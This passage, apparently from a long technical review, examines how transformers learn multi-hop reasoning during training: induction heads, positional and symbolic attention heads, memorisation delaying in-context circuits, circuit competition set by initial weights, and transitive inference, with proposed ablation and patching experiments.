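The equations also show a limit of theories that assume a model is trained in stages. Musat and colleagues note that most earlier theories assume one component is trained at a time while the others are frozen. In the three-parameter model, training α alone with γ at zero would never change the loss. If γ were trained alone, with the other two at zero, γ would have to reach about 4,300 before the answer received half of the attention. A staged analysis can show that each part can be learned once the others are in place, but it can't explain why they appear at the same time.

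These results show that the sequential query is enough to produce a jump without any guessing beforehand. The causal claim about the slow phase has weaker support, because the three-parameter model still has a wait before the jump. It lacks only the early fall in loss that guessing brings, from about 3.40 towards 1.61. Guessing therefore explains the modest progress before the jump, but not why the jump comes so late.

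The comparison also can't show whether guessing delays the sequential query or helps it form. The jump came around step 800 in the transformer and around step 1,000 in the small model, but these numbers aren't comparable because the transformer was trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003, and the small model with plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.1.

Intervening on the transformer itself would be more convincing. In the second layer, guessing relies on what the children attend to, while the sequential query relies only on what the query attends to. Researchers could prevent the children from attending to other tokens in that layer and see whether the jump comes earlier or later. They would also have to check that the model hadn't found another way to guess.

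The small model assumes that a token's own label and the labels copied to its position are separate, so they don't interfere. This assumption has some direct support, since the cosine similarity between value vectors and embeddings in the transformer was below 1/16, the typical level for random vectors of 256 entries.

### A heuristic before the general mechanism

On a task with variables, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found an additional phase between guessing and following the chain. They trained a small transformer on programs with a Python-like syntax that contain chains of assignments. Consider this program:

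a = 3
b = a
c = 7
d = c
e = d

To find the value of e, a model has to go from e to d, from d to c, and from c to 7. The lines for a and b form a distractor chain.

The model went through three phases. It first predicted numerical constants at random, then relied on a shallow heuristic that favored assignments early in the program, and finally developed a systematic mechanism for tracing chains of assignments. According to *Watch the Video Abstract*, on the study's companion website, memorization and shallow heuristics alone cannot solve the task. But a heuristic can still answer some of the questions, which is enough for training to reinforce it.

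Favoring early assignments can improve a model's accuracy because later lines have more chances to copy early values. In the program above, two of the first three variables hold a 3. If every later line copied a variable chosen at random from those above it, on average two thirds of the later variables would also hold a 3. A model could then do better than chance by answering with the first constant, without tracing any assignments. This could explain why the heuristic arose, depending on how the researchers generated their programs.

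In Guo and colleagues' dataset, the chains come in random order and each is equally likely to contain the answer, so a model that favors early or late facts cannot beat the 20% accuracy of guessing. This may be why their model had no such intermediate phase.

Wu and colleagues analyzed the final mechanism with causal interventions and found that the model uses its residual stream as an addressable memory. Specialised heads carry information between positions to keep track of assignments. This resembles the sequential query, where a child's position stores its parent until a later layer retrieves it.

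The heuristic remained in the first layers after this mechanism formed. The growing suppression of bridges in Guo and colleagues' model is similar. In both models, some heads or values may look puzzling at the end of training because they formed for an earlier solution.

Training proceeds differently when the facts are stored in the weights. *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* also describes three stages in transformers trained from scratch on symbolic multi-hop questions, but the first is memorisation. The models then generalise to new questions from the training distribution, and eventually to questions from other distributions. Memorisation can also affect in-context tasks if some facts recur across inputs.

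### Training along a few directions

Guo and colleagues chose their three parameters after seeing the trained model. Musat and colleagues instead derived a small set of parameters from the symmetries of the data, for the broad class of block-list tasks described earlier.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and that a is usually paired with b and c with d. A matrix that determines how strongly each token attends to each other token has 16 entries. But if the data stay equally likely when a and b change places, or when the two pairs do, the average gradient can't treat the tokens in a pair, or the two pairs, differently. It must have this form:

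| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | s | p | u | u |
| b | p | s | u | u |
| c | u | u | s | p |
| d | u | u | p | s |

Only three different numbers remain. If the embeddings average to zero, u also has no effect, so a token can attend only to copies of itself (s) or to its usual partner (p). The same reasoning holds for a vocabulary of any size.

Randomly shifting the blocks similarly restricts attention by position. In tasks with two-token blocks, a head can attend only to the same position or the one before it.

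A first-layer head has four directions. A second-layer head can apply the same four actions to either a token's original vector or what the first head stored. It makes this choice separately for the query and the key, which gives 16 directions. The output can read the token itself or its partner from four combinations of heads, which adds another eight. A two-layer model therefore has 28 directions in total, and the same count gives 100 for three layers.

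As described earlier, gradient descent on the whole data distribution never leaves the space of these directions if the weights start there. Besides the two symmetries of the data, the proof assumes that rare tokens get new random embeddings in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. It also makes three assumptions about the model:

- The embeddings of different common tokens are at right angles to each other and to the position vectors.
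- The product of the query and key matrices counts as a single learnable matrix.
- The values are fixed, and each head writes to a separate part of the residual stream.

The last assumption is the main simplification, because it means that heads learn where to attend but not what to copy. Musat and colleagues sketch an extension to learnable values but don't fully prove it, and they say the theory also extends to models with MLPs.

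The theorem covers only weights that start inside the space, and ordinary random weights almost always start outside it. In the researchers' experiments, the weights moved towards the space during training, but the researchers did not prove that this happens. The theorem also concerns the average gradient over all possible inputs. Real training estimates that gradient from small batches, and the random error in each batch can push the weights off the path they would follow under the average gradient.

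In the two-layer model, learning concentrated on four of the 28 directions:

1. The first head attends to the previous position.
2. The second head compares the token in question with what the first head has stored.
3. The output reads what the second head has retrieved.
4. The output converts the token in question directly into its usual partner.

The first three make up an induction head, and the fourth is memory. Musat and colleagues confirmed with ablations that the first three alone produce in-context learning and that the fourth alone produces recall from the weights.

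They also trained a model while removing everything outside these four directions after every step. Its learning curves closely matched those of the unrestricted model, so the other directions weren't needed for the observed learning, at least in this small setting. This is a stronger test than Guo and colleagues' comparison because the restricted model is still a transformer learning the same task.

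### When memorisation slows the induction head

The model memorised before its induction head formed. Memorisation needs only one of the four directions, while the induction head needs the other three, which are of little use separately.

Once the model can answer a question from memory, its loss on that question is close to zero, and so is the gradient. The induction head then learns almost only from the remaining questions, which multiplies its gradient by the factor given earlier, f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v. Here f_r is the share of questions about rare tokens, and f_v is the share of common-token questions with an unfamiliar partner. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.2, the model can answer 72 of every 100 questions from memory, so the factor is 0.28.

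With plain gradient descent and a constant factor of 0.28, the induction head would take about 3.6 times as long to form. Adam could make up for much of this delay, because it adjusts each weight's steps to the size of recent gradients.

The formula's error is on the order of |V|e^(−δ) + 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size and δ is the strength, in logits, of the memorised associations. With 1,000 tokens, the first term is about 6.7 when δ is 5, which is too large for the formula to be informative, and about 0.006 when δ is 12. The formula therefore describes the period after memorisation, not the competition while memory is still growing.

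Repeating the relevant pair in the input has the opposite effect. If the pair occurs b times, the gradient for the induction head becomes about b times as large, provided the input contains many more other pairs. In the example, two occurrences would raise the factor from 0.28 to 0.56.

Memorisation can't explain the plateau in Guo and colleagues' task, because fresh labels leave the model with effectively nothing to memorise. Their model's early solution was to guess, which reduces the gradient much less than memorisation does. The gradient on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. This value is 0.97 for an untrained model with 30 labels, 0.80 for one that guesses among five ends, and almost zero for one that answers confidently from memory. Memorisation can therefore remove most of the training signal for an in-context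 mechanism.

### How initial weights select a circuit

Memory and the induction head solve partly different tasks. Musat and colleagues also studied competition between circuits that solve exactly the same task, namely the three induction heads that can form in a three-layer model with one head per layer.

| Layers used | Attends to the previous token | Performs the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
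| 1 and 3 | Layer 1 | Layer 3 |
| 2 and 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |

The researchers varied the initial strength of two lookups and recorded which circuit formed. In one lookup, which the first circuit needs, the head in layer 2 matches what layer 1 has stored. In the other, which the third circuit needs, the head in layer 3 matches what layer 2 has stored.

Whether a circuit forms doesn't seem to depend only on how strong its own parts are at the start. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to form when its lookup started out strong. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 seemed to benefit from a strong lookup in layer 2, which it doesn't use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both lookups to start out strong, although it uses only one.

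Musat and colleagues attribute this to which circuits share parts. The two circuits that start in layer 1 both need a previous-token head there, so training one also helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both because it uses the same layers differently. A strong lookup for this circuit can therefore suppress the circuit in layers 1 and 3, so that the one in layers 1 and 2 forms instead.

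The results fit this explanation. Small changes in the initial weights caused the model to switch sharply between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others, while the boundary between the two cooperating circuits was more gradual. The learning curves for 12 random seeds also appear to support the explanation, which the researchers present as an interpretation, not a proof.

The experiments on memory and on initial weights used single-hop tasks. For two hops, Musat and colleagues only searched trained models for their circuits and did not study how these circuits compete. Their findings still suggest how initial weights would affect deeper models. In Guo and colleagues' three-layer model, the sequential query needs every layer, so the initial weights can't move it elsewhere. In a 12-layer model, the first layer still couldn't perform a hop, but a four-hop chain could use any four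 of the other 11 layers, which gives 330 possible sets.

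## Where training on the number task and the letter task diverges

Urrutia and colleagues followed the number model and the letter model from random starting weights to the end of training. At successive checkpoints, they measured accuracy for each hop count and calculated the positional and symbolic scores of all twelve heads. Both models started with the same kind of attention and ended with high accuracy, but during training they differed in the types of head they formed, the order in which they learned the hop counts, and which head formed last.

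### The same starting point

At first, the heads in both models spread their attention almost evenly over the input, so both of each head's scores were high. The exclusion principle implies that at least one score must fall as a head sharpens, and the score that stays high shows which type of head is forming.

The researchers also tracked the entropy of each head's attention, which measures how widely the attention is spread. For 17 tokens, entropy is 2.83 if all get the same weight and 0.39 if one token gets 94% and the others share the rest equally. They rescaled each layer's curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show when a head's attention narrowed but not by how much. After rescaling, a drop from 2.83 to 0.39 covers the same range as a drop from 2.83 to 2.5.

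In both runs, accuracy reached its highest level only once the heads the task relies on were pure. This doesn't show that purity caused the improvement. The loss rewards confidence as well as correct answers, so training can keep sharpening a head that already attends to the right token.

A simple test would be to halve all the attention logits of a trained model. Each head would still rank the tokens in the same order, but a token with 20 times the weight of another would now have only about 4.5 times as much, and most heads would no longer count as pure. If accuracy did not drop, the heads would need to rank tokens correctly but would not need to be pure. Doubling the logits at an earlier checkpoint would test whether sharper attention alone is enough to raise accuracy.

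### Two learning curves

The number model mastered one-hop questions first, then questions with two, three and four hops. The letter model improved on all four hop counts at almost the same time.

Each hop count makes up a quarter of the data, so the two patterns should produce overall curves with different shapes. The table shows the accuracy and loss of an idealised model that answers some hop counts perfectly and guesses among the eight target tokens on the rest.

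| Hop counts mastered | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 2.08 |
| One | 34.4% | 1.56 |
| One and two | 56.3% | 1.04 |
| One to three | 78.1% | 0.52 |
| One to four | 100% | 0 |

A model passes through every row if it learns one hop count at a time, but goes directly from the first row to the last if it learns them all together.

The number model formed both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter model formed only symbolic heads. The number model's positional heads became pure in steps. The last head the letter model needed was in layer 11, the twelfth and final layer, since the numbering starts at 0.

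Urrutia and colleagues connect the heads to the learning curves with an explanation that rests on three premises:

1. In the number task, each further hop needs another positional head.
2. The heads that carry a finished answer through the remaining layers form early, so they don't delay any hop count.
3. In the letter task, questions of every length depend on one symbolic head that forms late.

The first two premises would explain why the number model learns in steps, and the third would explain why the letter model learns everything together.

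### One positional head for each hop

The first premise predicts the stepwise rise in pure positional heads, which also follows from how Selective Index works. A model with only one such layer can answer every one-hop question but has to guess on the rest.

This also explains the order in which the model learns the heads. The first positional head is useful on its own because a quarter of the questions need only one hop. Once it works, a second head can help with two-hop questions, and so on. In Guo and colleagues' task, every question needed two hops, so neither lookup was useful alone.

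Mușat's *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides stronger evidence that easier questions help a model learn harder ones. He gave transformers four interleaved chains of symbols, each a random vector, and asked for the end of each chain. The training target included every symbol along the chain in one version of the task and only the last symbol in the other. He trained 64 transformers on each version, with between one and eight layers.

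When the target included every symbol, the models always learned the hops in order, from the first to the fifth. None of the 64 models trained with only the last symbol as the target learned even three-hop chains. Their error stayed above 0.7, and averaging the four possible answers would give an error of 0.75, so they may have done little better than guessing.

Mușat calls the intermediate targets an implicit curriculum. The number task has no intermediate targets, but its mix of one- to four-hop questions can serve the same purpose, because the one-hop questions train the first lookup directly. Such a curriculum isn't always necessary, since Guo and colleagues' model learned two-hop chains from final answers alone.

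The trained number model's RoPE angles also fit the first premise, though not perfectly. The layer after the four fast ones described earlier has an intermediate angle of 0.27 radians. It may be a fifth positional head, which four hops shouldn't need, or a mixture of the two types.

The scores are hard to compare with the premise because they measure only the last token and average over inputs. If the model follows Selective Index exactly, the query still holds a number in layer 1 on every input, but in layer 4 it does so only on four-hop questions. If the researchers scored the heads on the same mix of hop counts as in training, the head that makes the fourth hop possible would take a hop at the last token on only a quarter of the inputs and would only preserve an answer on the rest. If it preserved answers symbolically, its average score would be mostly symbolic even though it took the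 hop positionally. Calculating the scores separately for each hop count would avoid this problem.

Step size could also affect the order in which the number model learns. One-hop queries are always larger numbers than the queries that start longer chains. The longest chains also use small steps, since the first three steps of a four-hop chain add up to at most 8. So the model might master one-hop questions first partly because, at the last position, it learns what large numbers mean before it learns what small ones mean.

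Varying the length of the pre-target window would distinguish between the two explanations. With three tokens in that window, for example, one-hop queries would range from 4 to 11, so the same number could start either a short chain or a long one. If the model still learned one-hop questions before longer ones with the same query number, step size would not explain the order.

A more direct test of the first premise would be to limit the number of positional heads by restricting the RoPE angles, as Urrutia and colleagues did in their one-layer models. In the 12-layer model, researchers could allow fast angles in only the first one, two or three layers. If each hop needs its own positional head, the model should learn exactly as many hop counts as it has layers with fast angles. If it learned four hops with three such layers, it might be adding steps together, as in the doubling method described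 earlier.

### Heads that carry the answer forward

A one-hop answer can reach the query in the first layer, but the next eleven layers must then preserve it. Under the second premise, the heads that move the answer to the query form early. For one-hop questions, at least, the later layers must already be able to preserve the answer when accuracy rises, because otherwise the first positional head would not help.

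But this doesn't show that the model needs pure symbolic heads to keep an answer intact. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a head with almost uniform attention can preserve it if what the head adds is small or doesn't affect the readout.

Mușat found that heads can be idle in this way. He trained three transformers on three-hop chains, each with twelve layers and one head per layer, like the number and letter models. In each, only four heads were useful. He replaced the attention of the other eight with uniform attention or attention from each token to itself, and made the four useful heads attend only to the positions he expected. The error rose from below 0.01 but stayed below 0.05. When he also made a useful head's attention uniform, the error usually rose to between 0.17 and 0.89.

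Making the same replacement with uniform attention in the last seven layers of the number model would test whether the number task needs the symbolic heads that form there. If accuracy stayed high, it would not need them. Urrutia and colleagues say that the task requires both positional and symbolic heads, but training shows only that this model developed both, and their own construction can preserve an answer positionally.

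In Mușat's models, the first useful head copied information that later heads needed to find their targets. Making its attention uniform raised the error, but only to less than 0.1, probably because he had already fixed the later heads' attention by hand and they no longer needed that information. Researchers running such a test on the number model should therefore let the remaining heads compute their attention as usual.

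### One late head for every hop count

The third premise is the most surprising, because from the Retrieval operation alone we would expect the letter model to learn hop by hop too. A model with just one Retrieval layer could answer one-hop questions but not longer ones. The letter data also contain the same mix of hop counts as the number data, and so provide the same curriculum. Something must keep the letter model from benefiting from the first Retrieval layer before the others form.

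Urrutia and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to the symbolic head in the last layer. If the other heads are already in place but the model can't answer without this one, accuracy should rise for all hop counts when it forms. The timing is consistent with this, since it is the last symbolic head the task needs.

The last head's role is less clear, because even a four-hop chain could be finished long before the last layer. Unlike the Retrieval construction, the trained model keeps the old pairs in its residual stream, which could matter. After two hops from ge through ec to c2, the query's position might contain traces of all three. The last head might strengthen the answer by attending to other copies of c2, which would help with chains of any length. The number model has less need for this because Selective Index copies only letters, so no intermediate numbers build up. But the letter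 model's readout could also learn that letter pairs are never correct answers, and then the model wouldn't need a special head to remove them.

Causal evidence for a shared final stage comes from a different model. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, with eight heads per layer, on 17-line programs with chains of one to four assignments. They used activation patching, replacing the activations of one head at a time with those from a program that had a different number at the root of the chain.

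Heads in layers 6 to 9 carried the number along the chain, and three heads in layer 11 then moved it to the final position. The last token in these programs is a colon after the queried variable, so the model has to move even a one-hop answer to the colon. In the letter task, the query is itself the last token, so the most obvious reason for a separate output stage is absent.

Three interventions would test the late head in the letter model:

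- **Remove it after training.** Researchers could make each token in the last layer attend only to itself. If every hop count depends on the head, accuracy should fall for all four.
- **Insert it before the rise in accuracy.** They could copy the final weights of the last head into a checkpoint from just before the rise. If the other heads were only waiting for this one, accuracy should jump at once. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the rest of the model may also have changed how it represents the tokens.
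- **Block it from the start.** They could train a new model whose last layer has no working attention head. If that model also learned all the hop counts together, the learning pattern would not depend on a head in that layer.

The first test alone would show that the trained model uses the head, but not that the head's late formation caused the delay, since a head that forms early can also be essential at the end of training.

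### A possible role for the vocabulary

Another explanation for why the letter model learns chains of all lengths together is that it must learn which pairs share letters before it can take even one hop reliably. Once it has learned this for most pairs, every Retrieval layer can use the information, and chains of all lengths may become solvable within a short time.

The number model has fewer instructions to learn. In one pass through the 432,000 training sequences, each of the 16 numbers appears as the query about 27,000 times on average, compared with 6,750 for each of the 64 letter pairs. The last symbolic head may therefore form late because it also depends on the letters, in which case it would not be the only part of the mechanism still missing.

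Researchers could test this explanation by changing either task. For example, they could give the number task 64 instruction symbols, with four different symbols for each of the 16 distances, and reduce the number of possible answers to 64. The vocabulary would then have 128 tokens, as in the letter task, and the model would have to learn which symbols mean the same thing. If the model mastered all four hop counts together, the vocabulary would explain much of the original difference.

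Another experiment could make the letter task easier to learn by initializing each pair's embedding as the sum of one vector for its first character and another for its second. The embeddings would then encode from the start which pairs share a letter. If the model learned hop by hop in this setup, the late head could not be the reason it previously learned everything at once.

### Does the late head belong to the last layer?

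Even if one late head does control all the hop counts, it may have ended up in the last layer by chance in that training run. The three 12-layer models that Mușat trained on the same task used different layers.

| Model | Layers with useful heads, counted from 1 |
|---|---|
| A | 5, 7, 11, 12 |
| B | 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| C | 7, 10, 11, 12 |

All three models had a validation error below 0.01, although Model B didn't use its last layer. All three circuits reached the upper part of the network, so using a late layer seems common in these models even when the last one isn't necessary. None of the models found the smallest possible circuit, since three heads would have been enough for three hops.

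Training letter models with six, eight and sixteen layers would show whether the late head always forms in the last layer, stays at a fixed depth, or moves from run to run. If it always forms in the last layer, it may help prepare the answer for the readout. If its layer varies without affecting the learning curves, researchers should look for the function the task requires rather than a special layer.

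Mușat also trained a 24-layer model on four-hop chains. As in the letter model, a head in the last layer formed last, but it was used only for the fourth hop. By then, the model had already begun to retrieve the results of the earlier hops. So if a head in the last layer forms late, that doesn't necessarily mean all hop counts depend on it.

### How close together is "together"?

Whether a model appears to learn in steps or all at once also depends on how finely researchers measure. Mușat's 24-layer model clearly learned the hops in order, but every attention link in its circuit passed an average weight of 0.5 between epochs 447 and 528 of an 800-epoch run. A curve of overall accuracy with only a few checkpoints might show the four hops as a single jump. Mușat could see the order because he measured the error for each hop separately and saved the model every ten epochs.

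Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between accuracy and the heads that produce it. Their model's accuracy was about 12% for the first 800 steps and rose to 56% in the second phase, when the model relied on heuristics. In the third phase, which they date from step 34,000 to 105,400, accuracy rose to 99% and improved for all hop counts.

However, the mechanism for following chains developed gradually. The researchers patched the residual stream at different stages of training. For one-hop programs, the key vectors had a strong effect by step 60,000. The same pattern appeared later for two-hop programs, and for three and four hops the effects in the deeper layers were later and weaker. The curves for each hop count only partly show this order, because the heuristics could already answer many of the longer programs.

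The letter model might also learn the hops in order, but too quickly for the current checkpoints to show it. Saving checkpoints more often while accuracy rises would show whether the one-hop curve rises slightly before the others. A consistent order with shorter gaps would mean that the two tasks differ only in degree. If the four curves still rose together, or rose in a different order in each run, that would strengthen the case for a shared cause.

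### One run for each task

Each task had only one model, so the starting weights could partly explain all of these differences. In Musat and colleagues' experiments, the starting weights determined which circuit formed.

The shape of a learning curve may vary less between models than the location of individual heads. Wu and colleagues repeated their training with six random seeds, and all six runs went through the same three phases, with similar transition points and only slightly different speeds. However, they compared only overall accuracy across the runs, not which heads formed or the order in which the models learned the hop counts. Mușat's three models reached similarly low errors with different circuits. A second pair of models might therefore show the same contrast between the number and letter curves, but with the late symbolic head in another layer.

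Training ten more pairs of models to repeat the basic comparison would take about nine hours on similar hardware. Calculating the head scores is much slower. For each model, generating the attention weights took 5 hours on a GPU, and computing the scores took 8.5 hours on a CPU. But researchers don't need the scores to find out whether the number model always learns hop by hop and the letter model doesn't. They could calculate them later for the few runs that differ most.

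Running more seeds would only show how much of the difference between the tasks is due to chance. It would not remove the effect of the vocabularies or of step size, which don't change with the seed.

### What the number of hops measures

The number of hops, which researchers often use to measure difficulty, works well as a measure during training on the number task, where the model learns each additional hop later. In the letter task, the model learns to answer four-hop questions at almost the same time as one-hop questions, even though they need three more lookups. The hop count describes the chain in the input, not how many new components the model still has to form before it can follow that chain.

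In Wu and colleagues' model, the usual order was reversed during the second phase, when accuracy was higher on longer chains than on one-hop programs. Their method of generating programs tended to put the number at the root of a long chain in one of the first lines. The model had learned to favor the first line, and its accuracy rose above 90% when the answer was there. This heuristic helped less with one-hop programs, because their answers could appear on any line. At that stage, the answer's position predicted difficulty better than the number of hops did.

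The minimum number of layers gives another ranking. Mușat proves that if a token can attend only to tokens with which it already shares some information, a transformer needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow D hops in his task. One hop therefore requires at least one layer, and two, three or four hops require at least two, so two-hop and four-hop questions are equally difficult by this measure. The bound doesn't account for several practical limits, including that tokens can't attend to later ones, and Mușat expects real models to need more layers. In his experiments with five-hop chains, the later hops required deeper models.

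A model can therefore have low accuracy on four-hop questions because it lacks a fourth positional head or because it lacks something that one-hop questions also need. Its accuracy on shorter chains helps to distinguish these cases. If a number model answers three-hop questions but not four-hop ones, it probably lacks something needed for the last hop. If a letter model fails at every length, helping it learn which pairs share a letter may be more useful than adding more long chains to its training data.

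## Other task variants and where their training diverges

The number and letter tasks differ in the kind of lookup they require. Other researchers have varied the direction of the path, the intermediate results in the training target, the source of the facts, or whether the model writes out its steps. Few of these comparisons are as closely matched, but several examine in more detail how the models differ internally.

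### Writing a path backwards or forwards

In a tree, the path from a leaf up to the root is easier to find than the path down, because each node has only one parent but may have several children. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, trained one-layer transformers on both directions. In the backward task, the model writes the path from a goal leaf to the root. In the forward task, it first writes that same path and then writes it in reverse, from the root to the goal.

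Each edge is a single token that holds a parent and its child. The edges come in random order and the model has no position encoding, so every head is symbolic by the definition given earlier. The backward task needs only one head, which at each step finds and copies the edge whose child is the current node. That edge's parent then becomes the new current node.

The forward task needs two heads because the model also has to track its direction. Every token therefore carries a stage mark, backward or forward. A path head finds the next pair of nodes and swaps them, while a stage head chooses the mark for the new token. Suppose the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 4→5, and the goal is 5.

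| Step | Current node | Pair the path head finds | Pair written | Mark written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4→5, from the input | 5, 4 | backward |
| 2 | 4 | 2→4, from the input | 4, 2 | backward |
| 3 | 2 | 1→2, from the input | 2, 1 | backward |
| 4 | 1 | 2, 1, from step 3 | 1, 2 | forward |
| 5 | 2 | 4, 2, from step 2 | 2, 4 | forward |
| 6 | 4 | 5, 4, from step 1 | 4, 5 | forward |

The path head uses the input edges on the way up. On the way down, it uses the pairs it wrote on the way up, which already leave out wrong turns such as 1→3. It distinguishes the two by their marks, which are forward for the input edges and backward for the written pairs.

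The model switches from the backward stage to the forward stage at the root because of how the stage head scores tokens. A token gets one point if its second node is the current node and another if its first slot is empty, which is true only of the two tokens that name the root and the goal. It also gains about a quarter of a point if it has the current stage's mark and loses the same amount if it has the other mark. When the model reaches the root, the token that names the root scores 1 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.75. The highest-scoring token with a backward mark scores 1.25, so the stage head copies the forward mark.

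Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds these solutions when all trainable weights start at zero. For the backward task, the proof divides training into two phases. Attention to the correct edge grows to one half in the first phase, then sharpens in the second until the loss falls below a chosen limit.

In the forward task, both heads temporarily have preferences that would not work. The stage head's preference for the current mark starts at half a point or more. This is too strong for the model to turn at the root, because the head then gives the best tokens marked backward at least as high a score as the token that names the root. The preference later settles near a quarter. The gradients suggest that it starts too high because each path contains several steps at which the model must keep going backward but only one at which it must turn. On the way up, the path head first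 comes to prefer tokens marked backward over the input edges, then reverses that preference. The researchers also observed this reversal in their experiments.

The experiments used trees of depth 4 and a learning rate of 1 for the backward task, but depth 3 and a rate of 0.2 for the forward task, so their learning curves don't show directly when training on the two tasks diverges. The proofs give only upper limits on training time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching a tenfold lower loss raises that limit about tenfold for the backward task and 32-fold for the forward task. Both models solved new trees with up to three children per node, although they had trained only on trees in which every parent had exactly two.

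Yang and colleagues fixed the value matrices by hand, so the path head could output only nodes and the stage head only marks. During training, the model also received the correct previous steps as input, so neither head's mistakes affected the other's gradient. The study therefore explains how each head learns its assigned job, but not how two heads come to divide the work, though the researchers say the heads learn to specialize and coordinate autonomously. Training the value matrices as well would test whether the heads divide the work without being assigned jobs.

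### Training with and without intermediate results

In the retrieval experiments described earlier, Mușat found that transformers learned long chains when the training target included every symbol along the chain, but not when it included only the last. One possible reason for the failure is that the models had too few layers for the task.

His lower bound of log₃(2D) layers comes from counting how fast information can spread if it passes only between tokens that already have some in common. Each token starts with two pieces of information, its symbol and the position of its pair, and collects everything held by the tokens it attends to. The pieces form a line, and each token holds a continuous stretch of it. One layer can extend a stretch of n pieces by at most n − 1 at each end, so the longest stretch can grow from 2 pieces to 4, then 10, then 28. A chain of D hops covers 2D + 1 pieces,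 which gives the bound.

This bound can be tightened because the query is at one end of the line, where its stretch can grow in only one direction. By the same rules, this stretch reaches 1, 4 and 13 pieces beyond the query's symbol after one, two and three layers, and each hop takes two pieces.

| Hops | Minimum layers, published bound | Minimum layers, counted from the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
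| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 to 13 | 3 | 4 |

The stricter count fits two results mentioned earlier: an induction head needs two layers for one hop, and three layers with one head each are enough for three hops.

Without intermediate results, even the eight-layer models failed on three-hop chains, so too few layers can't explain the failures. The models with intermediate results learned longer chains of five hops, although both sets of models had the same range of depths, eight heads per layer and 10,000 training steps.

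But intermediate results add a direct error signal for every hop as well as easier questions. The inputs were no easier, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing short and long chains would have the same effect. Ten thousand steps may also be too few, since the first hop took about 3,600 steps to emerge in the 24-layer model even with intermediate targets. Two more runs would help to separate these explanations, a longer one on three-hop chains and another that mixes one-, two- and three-hop questions but has targets only for the final answers.

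Mușat traced each hop in that 24-layer model to particular heads. The heads in layers 14 and 21 formed an induction head that retrieved the first symbol after the query. The head in layer 22 used this result to retrieve the second symbol, and the heads in layers 23 and 24 retrieved the third and fourth. When he restricted attention to the paths in this circuit, the error rose only from 0.031 to 0.045.

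This order is consistent with an implicit curriculum, but Mușat traced heads only in models trained with intermediate targets. For the other models, he reports the loss, which shows that they failed but not whether they never formed an induction head or formed one but could not build on it.

### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers* (2025), Geerts, Clopath and colleagues kept the architecture and question type the same but changed where the model had to find the facts. Their task is transitive inference. Seven items have a hidden ranking from A to G, and the model must say which of two items ranks higher. The training questions cover only neighbors, such as B and C, while the test questions also cover more distant pairs, such as B and E.

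In the in-context version, the ranking changes with every input, and the input lists all six neighboring pairs in both orders with the correct labels. In the in-weights version, the listed pairs are irrelevant, so the model has to memorise a ranking that never changes. The model in both versions was a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs.

Both models learned the training questions but differed on the new ones. The in-weights model did better than chance at every distance, and better on distant pairs than on close ones. The in-context model did well on questions about neighbors but showed no transitive inference. It beat chance on pairs that included A or G, but those don't require chaining comparisons, because A always ranks higher and G always ranks lower.

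The effect of distance in the in-weights result suggests that the model compares item scores rather than reasoning over multiple hops. If it gives B, C, D and E the scores 6, 5, 4 and 3, the gap between B and C is 1 and the gap between B and E is 3, so the distant pair is easier. If it went from B to C, then to D and E, each extra step would add a chance of error, making the distant pair harder. The model's final representations fit the scoring explanation. Their main direction of variation, which accounted for about 41% of the variance, arranged the pairs roughly by signed distance in the ranking.

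The in-context model had a different mechanism. Its loss fell suddenly around step 12,000, at the same time as the second-layer heads began to attend to the context pair that matched the question. These heads formed an induction circuit with previous-token heads in the first layer. The circuit works for B and C because the input lists that pair with its label, but the input has no such entry for B and E.

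Geerts and colleagues used ablations to test whether these heads mattered. Removing any single second-layer head had little effect, except for head 4, which showed little induction behavior. They then removed every second-layer head except head 4 and one other. The model performed better when that other head attended more strongly to the matching pair. Several heads could apparently do the matching, while head 4 passed on something needed for the answer.

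However, putting facts in the context doesn't always lead to this solution. A model first trained to infer linear functions from examples in its input did show transitive inference in context, without forming induction circuits. So the failure came from how the model had learned to use the context, not from the context itself.

#### Combining memorised facts

A single scale can replace the chain in transitive inference, but not in the two-hop questions about Ruth's grandchild, where the model has to connect two separate facts. In *How Do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), the study with three training stages mentioned earlier, Ye and colleagues trained models on two-hop questions with and without the single facts. The models learned faster with the single facts but didn't need them. The second hop was harder to generalise than the first, and it depended on which combinations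 had appeared in the training questions. Successful reasoning also correlated with clusters in the models' hidden states, but this doesn't identify the heads responsible.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* tests a more extreme case, in which the model trains on single facts and never sees a two-hop question. The model might learn that Ruth's child is Paul and that Paul's child is Ida, yet fail to name Ruth's grandchild. The researchers' solution was to add examples, which they call identity bridges, in which the input and the answer are both Paul.

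Without these bridges, nothing in training pushes a model to represent Paul the same way as an answer and as an input. An activation-patching experiment on GPT-2 tested this by replacing the bridge entity in the second fact with the hidden state produced by the first. The patched model could not produce the correct answer in new combinations, so its representation of Paul as an answer did not work as an input.

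With the bridges, models could answer two-hop questions they had never seen. When some of the bridges were masked or corrupted, accuracy closely followed the share left intact. Accuracy was close to perfect with one type of first-hop relation but declined as the number of types rose to nine. LLaMA-, Qwen3- and Gemma-style models showed the same decline.

This ability doesn't require a chain of lookups either. A one-layer model with uniform attention could have it, even though such a model only adds up the output scores that each input token contributes. The numbers below are hypothetical.

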